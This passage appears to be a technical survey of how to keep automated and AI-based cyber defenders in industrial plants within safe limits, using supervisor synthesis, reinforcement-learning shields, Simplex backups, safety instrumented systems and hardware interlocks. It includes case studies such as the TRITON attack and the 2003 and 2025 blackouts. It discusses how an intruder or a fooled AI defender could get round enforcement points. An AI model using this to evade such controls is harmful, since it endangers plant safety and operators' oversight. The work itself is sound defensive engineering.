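Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues (2017), in *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability*, start from a list of forbidden states and uncontrollable transitions. The simplest way to compute a supervisor from such a list is to remove states in rounds:

1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
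3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing. This is the fixed point.
4. Disable every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a removed one.

Suppose a tank's level can be low, medium or high, and the tank overflows one step above high. While the PLC runs, it keeps the level within this range. A restart takes two periods, during which the inlet stays open and the level rises one step per period. The defender can choose when a restart begins, but it can't stop the water from rising during the restart.

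| Level | PLC running | Restarting, two periods left | Restarting, one period left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Medium | Kept | Removed in round 2 | Kept |
| High | Kept | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 |

The first round removes both restarting states with a high level, because the tank overflows in the next period. The second removes the state with a medium level and two periods left, because it leads to a state that the first round removed. The third removes nothing, so the supervisor permits a restart only when the level is low. A handwritten rule against restarting at a high level would allow a restart at a medium level, and the tank would overflow two periods later.

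Engineers usually add a second requirement, that the plant can always return to a chosen state such as full operation. As *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) explains, the algorithm then also removes states from which the plant can't return, and it repeats both kinds of removal until nothing changes. This prevents the supervisor from trapping the plant in a shutdown, but it doesn't guarantee that the plant will return to the chosen state.

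The computed supervisor can be much simpler than the model. In Ramadge and Wonham's example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, and the supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The model has 25 combinations of positions, but the supervisor needs only two states. Once either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor keeps the other in its own.

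### One emergency stop that requires another

Delaval, Hore and colleagues in Grenoble applied synthesis to intrusion response in *Discrete Control of Response for Cybersecurity in Industrial Control* (2020). They used Heptagon/BZR, a programming language whose compiler includes a synthesis tool. The programmer describes how each part of the system behaves, lists the variables the controller may set, and states a property to enforce. The compiler then generates the controller.

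Their introductory example has two PLC programs, each in nominal, degraded or safe mode. In safe mode, a program sends an emergency stop to its equipment, and the model has no transition out of it. The property to enforce is that the second program is in safe mode whenever the first is. A plant might need this if the second program's machine would otherwise keep feeding material to the first program's machine.

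In the introductory version, the controller decides when each program stops. In the full model, a human operator can also order a stop at any time, and the controller has to treat that order as uncontrollable. Suppose the operator can stop the first program, and a stop takes priority over any other change of mode. The two programs have nine combinations of modes, and the property forbids two of them: the first program in safe mode with the second in nominal or degraded mode. The controller would then behave as follows:

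1. Both programs start in nominal mode.
2. An order arrives to degrade the first program. The property still holds, so the controller does nothing.
3. The operator stops the first program. In the same step, the controller stops the second, and both enter safe mode together.

The controller may stop the second program alone, but never the first alone. The compiler derived the instruction "if the first program stops, stop the second" from the property, without anyone writing it.

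This works because the model lets the controller read the operator's order and respond within one step. In Ramadge and Wonham's basic theory, events happen one at a time and a supervisor can only disable them. The operator's stop would leave the second program running for a moment, which the property forbids, so the algorithm would remove the starting state and find no supervisor. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can also force events, which would help if the property allowed the second stop to come immediately after the first. Two pieces of real equipment never stop at exactly the same instant, so engineers have to check that a short delay is harmless.

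### Moving a control program off a compromised PLC

The main case in the Grenoble paper is a process with two tanks. The product undergoes one transformation in the first tank, then flows into the second tank for another. Each tank has its own PLC, but either PLC can control either tank because the sensors and valves connect to remote terminal units (RTUs), simple devices that pass readings and commands over the network.

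When the detection system reports that an attacker has compromised a PLC, the controller shuts that PLC's port on the network switch, and the other PLC takes over its control program. Both PLCs already hold a version of the program for this situation, which an external signal activates, so no code has to be sent during the attack. The researchers simulated the tanks but used real PLCs and RTUs.

The controller has to respect several constraints:

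- **Memory.** All the programs on a PLC must fit in its memory. Engineers load them before the plant starts.
- **Cycle time.** The active programs on a PLC must all finish within one cycle.
- **Critical phases.** A program may be in a phase when the controller can't move it, for example because its internal timer determines how long a production step lasts.
- **Emergency stops.** The operator or the controller can stop any subsystem at any time, and some stops require others.
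- **Isolation.** A PLC under attack must not run any program.

Delaval and colleagues simulated a slightly larger version with three programs. The first PLC has 50 milliseconds per cycle and the second has 40.

| Program | Time, nominal | Time, degraded | Before the alarm | After an alarm on the first PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 ms | 10 ms | First PLC, nominal | Emergency stop |
| P2 | 30 ms | 15 ms | First PLC, nominal | Second PLC, degraded |
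| P3 | 25 ms | 15 ms | Second PLC, nominal | Second PLC, nominal |

P1 is in a critical phase when the alarm arrives, so the controller can't move it and has to stop it. P2 moves to the second PLC, where its degraded version and P3 together use exactly 40 milliseconds.

When several configurations satisfy all the constraints, the controller picks one with as many programs as possible in nominal mode. If P1 had not been in a critical phase, the second PLC could have run all three programs in degraded mode, since 10 + 15 + 15 = 40. But that configuration has no program in nominal mode, so the controller would have kept one program in nominal mode and stopped another, which also satisfies the constraints. Most plant engineers would probably prefer to keep all three subsystems running, and that would require an objective that also penalizes stops.

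The guarantees hold only if at least one PLC remains free of attack, the switches are secure, and the controller can reach the healthy PLCs. The researchers acknowledge that a flood of network traffic could break the last condition. They also assume that RTUs are too simple to be targets. This is a large assumption because the design puts every sensor and valve behind an RTU. An attacker who controlled one could move the valves directly, and moving programs between PLCs wouldn't help. The model also treats every alarm as correct and never returns an isolated PLC to service, so a false alarm permanently removes a healthy PLC.

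### How quickly the models grow

Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm takes at most as many rounds as the number of states in the plant model times the number in the requirement model. This is manageable for small models, but each new component multiplies the number of states. Seven programs with three modes each have 2,187 combinations of modes, and 14 have almost 4.8 million, not counting where each program runs.

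Delaval and colleagues measured this growth on systems with equal numbers of programs and PLCs. Synthesis time rose exponentially, and their method could handle up to about seven of each. Choosing the best configuration at each step made synthesis slower by several orders of magnitude. They argue that seven is still useful, because operators of large plants divide their networks into segments that engineers can treat separately. Synthesis also happens before the plant starts, so slow synthesis doesn't delay the response to an attack.

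Engineers can also split the requirement and compute a supervisor for each part. Suppose a plant model has 1,000 states and each of two requirements has ten. By Ramadge and Wonham's estimates, checking the combined requirement takes on the order of 100,000 steps, while checking the two separately takes about 10,000 each. However, the two supervisors can block each other. If one allows the first PLC to restart only after the second, and the other requires the opposite order, the plant could return to full operation under either supervisor alone but not under both. Designers therefore have to check the supervisors for conflicts before combining them.

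### Solving the problem during the attack

In later work, the Grenoble group computes the new configuration after an attack begins. *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks* (Vaudey, Delaval and colleagues, 2024) uses constraint programming, in which a solver searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Whenever the detection system reports a compromised device, the solver looks for somewhere else to run each of that device's programs. The group's software generates this reconfiguration controller from a description of the plant as zones linked by conduits, the layout that the IEC 62443 security standards recommend.

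They tested the controller on generated models and on real PLCs running a small training factory. A longer preprint, *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks*, also measures how many devices an attacker has to compromise before a critical application must stop. Operators can compare this number with the cost of another spare PLC.

Vaudey's doctoral thesis, *Reconfiguration des systèmes de contrôle industriels en réaction aux cyberattaques* (2025), adds two steps. The system transfers a program's execution state to the new device and changes the firewall rules so that the program can still communicate from there. In the training factory, reconfiguration was fast enough to keep the plant under control as devices were compromised. On large synthetic plants, the solver took too long for a real-time response.

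The thesis therefore also tries precomputed solutions and fixed-time heuristics. Stored solutions are quick to look up, but they cover only the situations solved in advance. A heuristic can meet a deadline, but it may miss the best configuration or fail to find a valid one. An enforcement point could safely use either by checking each proposed configuration against the constraints, which is much easier than finding one. A poor heuristic would then cause unnecessary stops but wouldn't break the constraints.

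The same technique can help with ordinary faults. *Model-based Self-adaptive Management in a Smart Grid Substation* describes using constraint programming to reallocate control functions among computers in a substation of the French transmission company RTE.

### Turning alerts into firewall rules

Many defensive actions only change which machines can communicate. React-VEREFOO, a tool from the Polytechnic University of Turin, computes such changes for networks with several firewalls. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation Through Firewall Reconfiguration* (Bringhenti, Pizzato and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that needs an administrator only at the start, to supply a map of the network and a list of requirements. The requirements specify which traffic the firewalls must block (isolation) and which traffic must get through (reachability).

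When an intrusion detection system logs an attack, the software turns the log entry into a new isolation requirement and then solves a maximum satisfiability modulo theories (MaxSMT) problem. Unlike the SMT solver in Cedar's tools, a MaxSMT solver distinguishes between hard constraints and weighted soft constraints. Among the solutions that satisfy every hard constraint, it looks for the one with the highest total weight of satisfied soft constraints.

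The security requirements are the hard constraints:

- Isolation: on every path the traffic could take, at least one firewall blocks it.
- Reachability: on at least one path, no firewall blocks it.

The soft constraints favour small changes. For example, the solver might gain 20 points for each empty location where it doesn't add a firewall, but only 10 for each existing firewall it leaves unused. If it needs one firewall, it therefore scores higher by using an existing one. This also saves time, because starting a new virtual firewall can be slow.

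One test simulated a port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's network ports to find an open one. The detection system raised an alert after 20 connection requests from one source within 60 seconds. The existing requirements let every address in a range reach the target. The software narrowed this permission to a single address that was not the attacker's, and the solver changed one rule on one existing firewall. When the researchers repeated the scan, it failed. *A demonstration of an autonomous approach for cyberattack mitigation* (Pizzato, Bringhenti and colleagues, 2025) showed the same loop responding to a flood of ping messages.

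The solver guarantees that the new configuration meets all the current requirements if the models of the network and its devices are accurate. But a reachability requirement that covers a range of machines is met as long as traffic from at least one of them gets through. If a plant needs both HMIs to reach a PLC, each HMI needs its own requirement.

The tool's speed depends on how much changes. In the team's tests on a network with 140 endpoints and 30 requirements, a 10% change took an average of 2.5 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for recomputing the whole configuration. In the KTH network, only the faster method would finish within one of the attacker's 30-second moves. With 200 to 500 requirements, of which 30% changed, the tool reduced the average time by 60%. It saves time by considering only the parts of the network that the new requirements affect, so it may use slightly more firewalls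 and rules than necessary.

### Shields for learned defenders

In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied synthesis to reinforcement learning. They introduced the shield, a computed component that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions during and after training. A shield could remove "reset everything" from the KTH defender's seven choices whenever that action might stop both PLCs.

Basic supervisory control assumes that the supervisor can see every event, but a network defender can't see the attacker's moves. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) computes shields for partially observable Markov decision processes, the type of model that Le and Stadler use. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of states with probability above zero. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid harm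 afterwards, whichever of those states is the true one.

Suppose the level sensor in the earlier tank is faulty, and the defender estimates a 99% chance that the level is low and a 1% chance that it is medium. A probability threshold might allow a restart, but the shield blocks it because restarting at a medium level would make the tank overflow. The guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of these estimates, because to compute a shield, engineers need to know only which changes and observations are possible, not how likely they are.

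A shield would therefore work better for rules about things the plant reports reliably, such as which PLCs are running, than for rules about which hosts are compromised. If any packet count is possible in any state, the counts never rule out any state, and the shield would have to treat every host as possibly compromised. The shield also needs its own record of possible states, because the KTH defender's particle filter can miss unlikely ones.

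Uncertainty makes synthesis much more expensive. A model with ten states has 1,023 possible belief supports, and a model with 20 has more than a million. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the model into pieces, compute a shield for each piece, and allow an action only if all the shields do. They tested this on simulated grids:

| Task | States in the whole model | One shield | Shields for separate pieces |
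|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a 16 × 16 maze with traps | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Cross a 20 × 20 maze with traps | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Drive a rover without running out of fuel | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept a robot before it escapes | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The time depends on more than the number of states. The maze with 257 states took almost two hours in total, while a version of the interception task with 9,690 states took 31 minutes. In the maze, the agent can tell only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so it has many possible positions to consider. The KTH model has 7,500 states, which is within the range of these tests, but its attacker is also mostly hidden.

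A shield remains safe if its model includes changes that can't really happen, though it may be stricter than necessary. But if the model leaves out a change that can happen, such as an attack technique nobody anticipated, the agent may violate the requirement. Carr and colleagues also note that a shield can ensure that an agent eventually reaches its goal but doesn't limit how many steps it takes. A defender with such a shield might restore a tank too late.

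### When no solution exists

If the algorithm removes the plant's starting state, no controller can meet the requirement in that model. Delaval and colleagues point out that synthesis then serves as verification, because it exposes a design problem before an attacker could.

Suppose the two-program example is changed so that an order to degrade a program takes priority over an order to stop it. If the operator stops the first program in the same step as an order arrives to degrade the second, the second enters degraded mode even if the controller orders it to stop. The controller can't prevent this violation of the property, so the algorithm would find no solution. The engineers could fix the design by giving stop orders priority.

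In other cases, they might relax the requirement, give the controller another action or install a spare PLC. They could also add an assumption, for example that the two orders never arrive together. Adding an assumption is the easiest way to get a solution, but it doesn't make the plant safer unless the assumption is true.

If a tool times out, a controller may still exist, and engineers may be able to find it by dividing or simplifying the model. The tool should report a timeout separately from a proof that no controller exists, because an operator who mistakes a timeout for a proof might give up a requirement that the plant could have met.

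A solver that runs during an attack also needs a fallback. In the Grenoble model, the controller can always put a program in safe mode. React-VEREFOO avoids most conflicts by letting new isolation requirements override old reachability requirements before the solver starts. If an alert identifies an HMI as the attacker, the software withdraws that HMI's permission to reach a PLC and finds a correct configuration without that connection. For a plant, it may be better to mark such connections as protected, so that the solver finds no solution after such an alert and an operator decides whether to cut the connection.

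## Keeping the physical process safe when the defender acts

A supervisor computed from a model with three water levels can forbid a badly timed restart, but a real tank fills continuously, so engineers have to work with actual volumes and times. Automatic isolation can also cause problems. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* that it is ordinary in office networks but violates operating assumptions on the plant floor.

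### Restarting a PLC while its tank fills

While a controller reboots, valves and pumps keep following the last command they received (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*). If that command opened the inlet valve, water keeps coming in until the program runs again and closes it.

Suppose a tank holds 10,000 litres and fills at 40 litres a second, with nothing flowing out. A restart takes 40 seconds, and the inlet valve then takes 10 seconds to close. To be cautious, the calculation treats the valve as fully open until it has closed.

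| Level when the restart begins | Level when the program runs again | Level when the valve has closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 L | 9,100 L | 9,500 L | Safe |
| 8,000 L | 9,600 L | 10,000 L | Exactly full |
| 8,300 L | 9,900 L | – | Overflows while the valve closes |
| 9,000 L | – | – | Overflows during the restart |

The highest safe level for a restart is the capacity minus the water that can arrive in the meantime:

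V ≤ C − q(Tᵣ + Tᵥ) = 10,000 − 40 × (40 + 10) = 8,000 litres

Here C is the capacity, q the inflow, Tᵣ the restart time and Tᵥ the valve's closing time. The enforcement point must block a restart above this level.

The formula has to use worst-case values. If the tank is filling at 20 litres a second, the formula gives a limit of 9,000 litres, but an intruder who controls the PLC could open the valve fully just before the restart. If a restart occasionally takes 60 seconds, the limit drops to 7,200 litres. Allowing for a sensor error of up to 100 litres and a reading up to two seconds old would lower the original limit to 7,820 litres. The reading also has to come from a source other than the suspect PLC, which could falsely report a half-empty tank.

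An intruder can hold the inlet valve open even if the enforcement point refuses the restart, so above 8,000 litres the defender needs another way to close it before restarting the PLC.

### A verified backup

The Simplex architecture provides such a fallback. An unverified controller normally runs the plant, a simple verified controller serves as the backup, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). In aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains.

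The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Abdi and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, keeps the plant within its limits from then on. If the tank's backup closes the inlet, the recoverable region ends at 9,600 litres, because up to 400 more can arrive while the valve closes. At 9,800 litres with the inlet fully open, the tank hasn't overflowed yet, but closing the inlet may no longer prevent an overflow.

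*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one decision rule. Before each control interval, the module checks what would happen if the unverified controller ran for that interval and the backup then took over. With one-second intervals, up to 40 litres can flow in before the next check, so the module must switch to the backup at 9,560 litres.

A restart changes this calculation if the backup is a program on the same PLC, because the backup also stops for 40 seconds. In that time 1,600 litres can arrive, and subtracting them from 9,600 gives the earlier limit of 8,000. If the backup runs on a separate device with its own connection to the valve, it can close the inlet while the PLC is down, and a restart at 9,000 litres is safe.

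*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every control cycle. An AI defender must therefore be unable to restart or isolate either one. *S3A* (2012) moves both to a dedicated chip to protect the plant from malware in the main controller. Nesti and colleagues keep everything on one chip but separate the learned controller with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines.

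Abdi and colleagues use restarts as a defence in their own right. Their system reboots from read-only memory at intervals, on the assumption that an attacker takes full control as soon as the network connection reopens. A restart time is acceptable under three conditions:

1. No command the attacker could give takes the plant outside its limits before the reboot finishes.
2. From any state the attacker could have caused by then, the backup keeps the plant within its limits.
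3. The backup reaches the recoverable region within a set time.

For a simulated warehouse heating system, the longest safe interval between restarts was 6,235 seconds, and the main controller was available 99.9% of the time. For a small laboratory helicopter, the longest interval was 1.23 seconds, and availability was only 64.3%. Slow processes such as filling tanks are therefore good candidates for automatic restarts. The paper lists power grid components among the systems that can become unstable quickly. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors report correctly.

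### The barrier condition

Engineers can use a barrier function to prove that a controller keeps a plant within its limits. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) defines it as a function B of the plant's state that is zero on the boundary of the safe region, zero or negative inside, and positive outside. If B never increases inside the region, a plant that starts there stays there.

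For the tank, B can be the level minus the capacity, V − 10,000. The basic condition would then forbid any filling. A looser version lets B rise, but more slowly as the plant nears the boundary:

dB/dt ≤ −αB

For the tank, this becomes net inflow ≤ α(10,000 − V). If α is 0.1 per second, the limit at 9,000 litres is 100 litres a second, so the inlet can stay fully open. At 9,800 litres the limit is 20 litres a second, and at 10,000 it is zero. The remaining space can shrink by at most a tenth of its current size per second, so it never runs out.

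The valve has to be fast enough to follow this rule. Throttling starts at 9,600 litres, where the flow must fall by 4 litres a second every second. A valve that closes evenly over 10 seconds is just fast enough. With a larger α, the rule would require a faster valve than the tank has.

The condition also assumes that something can adjust the flow at every moment. At 9,000 litres, an inflow of 40 satisfies it, so a check of only that moment would allow a restart. But the backup runs on the same PLC, so nothing can throttle the inlet for the next 40 seconds, and the tank overflows. The enforcement point therefore has to predict the level for the whole period without control before it allows the restart.

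Adhikary and Dey's method for designing backups also takes a recovery deadline as input. A plant needs such a deadline if, for example, it can run without a pump for only ten minutes.

### A Simplex test on a robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex system on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They computed the recoverable regions of the backup controllers in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each candidate. While the robot drove, the decision module predicted its position and switched to a backup if the predicted state was outside those regions.

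In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The decision module looked one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. These simulations used the same equations of motion as the proof, which leave out wheel slip and delays in the motors. On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly. Adding up their tests on circular tracks gives:

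| Look-ahead | Times a backup took over | Violations of the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The longest look-ahead worked, but the researchers chose it by experiment. Even if the 70 interventions were a random sample, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 4%. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model, so that the margin can come from a proof.

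The decision module took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst measured case, well within the control period of 50 milliseconds. It also supervised a neural network that had learned to drive from human examples. In three runs on an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, a backup took over three times and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

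*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of runtime enforcement where complete verification of a learned system is still infeasible. For an AI defender, the equivalent of wheel slip might be a restart that takes longer than the time given in the manual, or a valve that has stiffened with age.

### Alarms that come too late

A plant can leave the recoverable region before anyone detects an attack. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) describe a water tank that holds 100 units and has an alarm at 90. The attacker speeds up the inflow when the level is just below the alarm. By the time the response begins, the level is 96 and rising by 1.5 units a second. The inlet valve takes three seconds to close, so the level passes 100 even though the alarm and the response both work as designed.

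The defender's response can also create a new hazard. In one chemical plant example, operators cool an overheating reactor and vent its gases to a scrubber, which neutralises them. This is normally correct, but the attacker has already pushed the process so far that more venting could overload the scrubber and release toxic gas.

Abbas and colleagues built a tool that searches for such attacks and tried it on three testbeds. In 392 of the 517 scenarios it generated (76%), the plant's recovery procedure failed or caused another violation. The tool looks specifically for such cases, so this share isn't an estimate for real attacks. The shares were 7% and 8% among attacks generated by two earlier tools. Raising alarms earlier, limiting how fast equipment can change and adding recovery steps cut the 392 cases to 111.

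### Safety instrumented systems

None of those testbeds had a safety instrumented system (SIS), an independent protective system that brings a plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. On the example tank, an SIS would consist of a second level sensor, a separate logic device and a separate shut-off valve. The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Both require the protective system to be independent enough of ordinary control that a control failure doesn't also disable it.

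The standards grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that act no more than once a year, the level corresponds to an average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function won't work when the plant needs it:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
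| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These targets apply even to a device whose logic is fixed and proven correct, because sensors can still drift and valves can still stick. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks open once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of order 0.5% of the time. If nothing else in the system fails, that meets SIL 2.

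An AI defender can make the plant less safe without touching the safety instrumented system (SIS). If ordinary control lets the tank rise too far once in ten years, and the SIS fails to stop it 0.5% of the time, the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years. If the defender's mistaken responses raise the rate of such events to one a year, the tank overflows about once in 200 years.

International guidance on machine learning in this field is still developing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report and sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to design safety functions. An AI defender behind a fixed enforcement point is closest to the second case. A technical specification of the same name is due to follow. Part 1 will contain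 requirements. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

### TRITON

The probability of failure on demand covers random faults, not an intruder who rewrites the safety program. In 2017, attackers tried to do this at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, using malware known as TRITON or TRISIS. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that the malware let them replace the logic in Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. The company disclosed in January 2018 that the malware also exploited a previously unknown flaw in older controller firmware to gain higher privileges. According to CyberArk's *Anatomy of the Triton Malware Attack*, the attackers had worked out the protocol for loading programs and written their own version.

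The controller accepts new software only when its physical key switch is in the "program" position. Dragos reports that the switch was in that position during the attack. If it had been set to "run", the attackers would have had to wait for someone to turn it back or find an accomplice on site. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that the plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against standard practice.

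McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* reports that an accidental shutdown of the plant revealed the attack. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that the controllers' redundant processors had failed a check on their program code. The controllers then went to their safe state, which stopped the process. This design may have prevented something worse, but it didn't keep the attackers out.

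If an AI defender could load programs onto the safety controllers, an intruder who fooled it could do the same. The simplest precaution is to give the defender no connection through which it can change the safety instrumented system (SIS).

### When protective devices spread a failure

Protective devices can also cause harm even when each one works correctly. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official US–Canada task force traced the start of the uncontrolled cascade to a relay on the Sammis–Star transmission line in Ohio.

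This type of relay divides voltage by current and disconnects the line if the result is too low, which normally indicates a short circuit. But an overloaded line with a low voltage can also produce a low result. If the voltage falls to 90% of normal and the current rises to 150%, the ratio drops to 60% of normal. The Sammis–Star line had no short circuit when its relay tripped. Its power moved to other lines and overloaded them, and more relays tripped. Most of the cascade was over within about seven minutes.

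The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved high voltage instead. An expert panel's final report, published by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), attributes it to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect themselves, but losing one that was helping to hold the voltage down raises the voltage further for the others. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Both countries lost their entire load, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

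Load shedding, another automatic defence, disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, to restore the balance between supply and demand. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that load shedding operated in Spain and Portugal but couldn't stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, because the lines carry less power.

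### What many defenders must prove together

AI defenders could interact in the same way. Suppose ten industrial sites each have a defender that may disconnect up to 50 megawatts of generation, and the regional grid can withstand a sudden loss of 300 megawatts. Each defender is safe alone, but if a faulty software update triggers the same false alarm at every site, they disconnect 500 megawatts at once. Lowering each site's allowance to 30 megawatts keeps the total within the limit, but a site that really needs to disconnect more will need permission.

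Two defenders can also break a safety rule by acting at the same time. Suppose two defenders in the KTH network each look after one PLC, and each may restart it only while the other PLC is running. If both check at the same moment, both restarts go ahead and neither PLC is running. The defenders need a shared lock that only one can hold at a time, and a rule for what happens if the defender holding it loses its network connection.

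In a power grid, the sites also affect each other physically. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) models small grids in which inverters convert direct current to alternating current. The equation for each inverter has the form

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + gᵢ(xᵢ)uᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term describes the inverter's own behaviour, the second describes the effect of its control signal u, and the sum describes the effect of its neighbours. A proof that leaves out the sum, or treats the neighbours as constant, doesn't hold once they react.

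The proof must therefore show that, from every state in the joint safe region, every combination of orders that the enforcement points would allow at the same time keeps the whole system in that region, even during delays and lost messages. Checking the combinations one by one quickly becomes impractical, since ten defenders with seven actions each have more than 282 million. Fixed allowances make the proof easier, because engineers can check the worst total effect and then verify separately that each defender stays within its share.

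The model must also include the protective devices that will react to the defenders' actions. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that small solar installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the transmission grid is within limits. A proof that covered only the transmission grid would miss the disconnections this sensitivity can cause.

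## Enforcing limits in hardware

All the proofs so far assume that the enforcement point applies the rules its designers wrote. If the enforcement point runs as an ordinary program on the defender's computer, an intruder who takes over the operating system can edit the rules or stop the program. Hardware can enforce a limit even when an attacker controls both the defender and its operating system.

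The available mechanisms differ in how much they can express and how much has to work correctly. Roughly, from simplest to most complex:

| Mechanism | A rule it could carry | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch or wired interlock | No PLC restart above 8,000 litres | A switch, a relay and the wiring |
| One-way network device | The defender never changes the safety instrumented system | An optical link and the cabling around it |
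| Command filter in programmable logic | Never set the inflow above 30 litres a second | A small circuit and its configuration |
| CHERI processor | The code that reads logs never writes to the policy | The processor and the software that hands out memory |
| Verified separation kernel | Every order passes through the enforcement point | The processor, the unproved parts of the kernel and the enforcement point's own code |
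| Trusted execution with attestation | Only the approved enforcement program receives the PLC passwords | The processor, its firmware, the manufacturer's keys and the program |

### Switches and wires

The tank in the earlier example can safely go through a PLC restart only when it holds 8,000 litres or less. Engineers could run the restart signal through a float switch that opens the circuit above that level. While the switch was open, no software could get the signal through, whatever an attacker had done to the defender. A broken wire would also block the restart, which is the safer failure.

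The float can still stick in the low position. The interlock also does nothing if the PLC accepts a restart command over the network, so engineers have to disable network restarts. A key switch depends on someone turning it back, and at the plant that TRITON hit, the switch was in the "program" position.

In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues for this kind of design. Steffenson manages a research portfolio at Idaho National Laboratory, which has long promoted methods for finding a plant's worst possible failures and making them impossible to trigger digitally. Steffenson says redesign is becoming more competitive as continuous cyberdefence gets more expensive, but gives no figures.

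### One-way network devices

A one-way network device, or data diode, typically has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. Data can cross in only one direction because nothing on the receiving side can send light back. If the device carries plant readings out to an AI defender, no command can return through it, even if an attacker controls the defender completely.

This also means that the defender can't take binding actions through the device, so it can only detect attacks and make recommendations. A data diode therefore suits equipment that the defender should monitor but never act on, such as a safety instrumented system.

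A data diode lets data travel in only one direction but doesn't check its content, so a forged reading passes through as easily as a true one. Most network protocols also rely on replies, which the diode blocks, so software on each side has to imitate them. The receiver can't request a lost message again.

### Filtering commands in a circuit

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that engineers can configure as a custom circuit. Placed on the cable between the defender and a PLC, it can read each command and drop those that break a rule. It needs no operating system, so there is none for an intruder to take over.

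In Modbus, the protocol of the KTH network, a command to change one setting contains a one-byte function code, a two-byte address and a two-byte value. A filter could allow only one function code, one address (the tank's inflow setting) and values up to 30 litres a second. About 1.1 trillion commands of this form are possible, but the rule is simple enough for a solver to check them all at once. This proof covers only the circuit's design, so engineers also have to prevent anyone from reconfiguring the chip over the network.

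The cap doesn't raise the safe level for a restart, because an intruder inside the PLC can still open the valve fully without sending any command through the filter.

A filter also can't check whether an alert is true. Suppose a forged alert causes the defender to set the inflow to zero. Zero is within the cap, so the command passes and the tank may run dry. A minimum inflow would prevent this, but it would also block the command when the tank does need to stop filling.

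### Memory protection in the processor

More complex rules need a general-purpose processor, and software on such processors often has memory errors. Suppose the enforcement point reserves 64 bytes for a username and an attacker enters a 300-byte one. A program that doesn't check the length might write the extra 236 bytes over whatever comes next in memory, which could be the policy.

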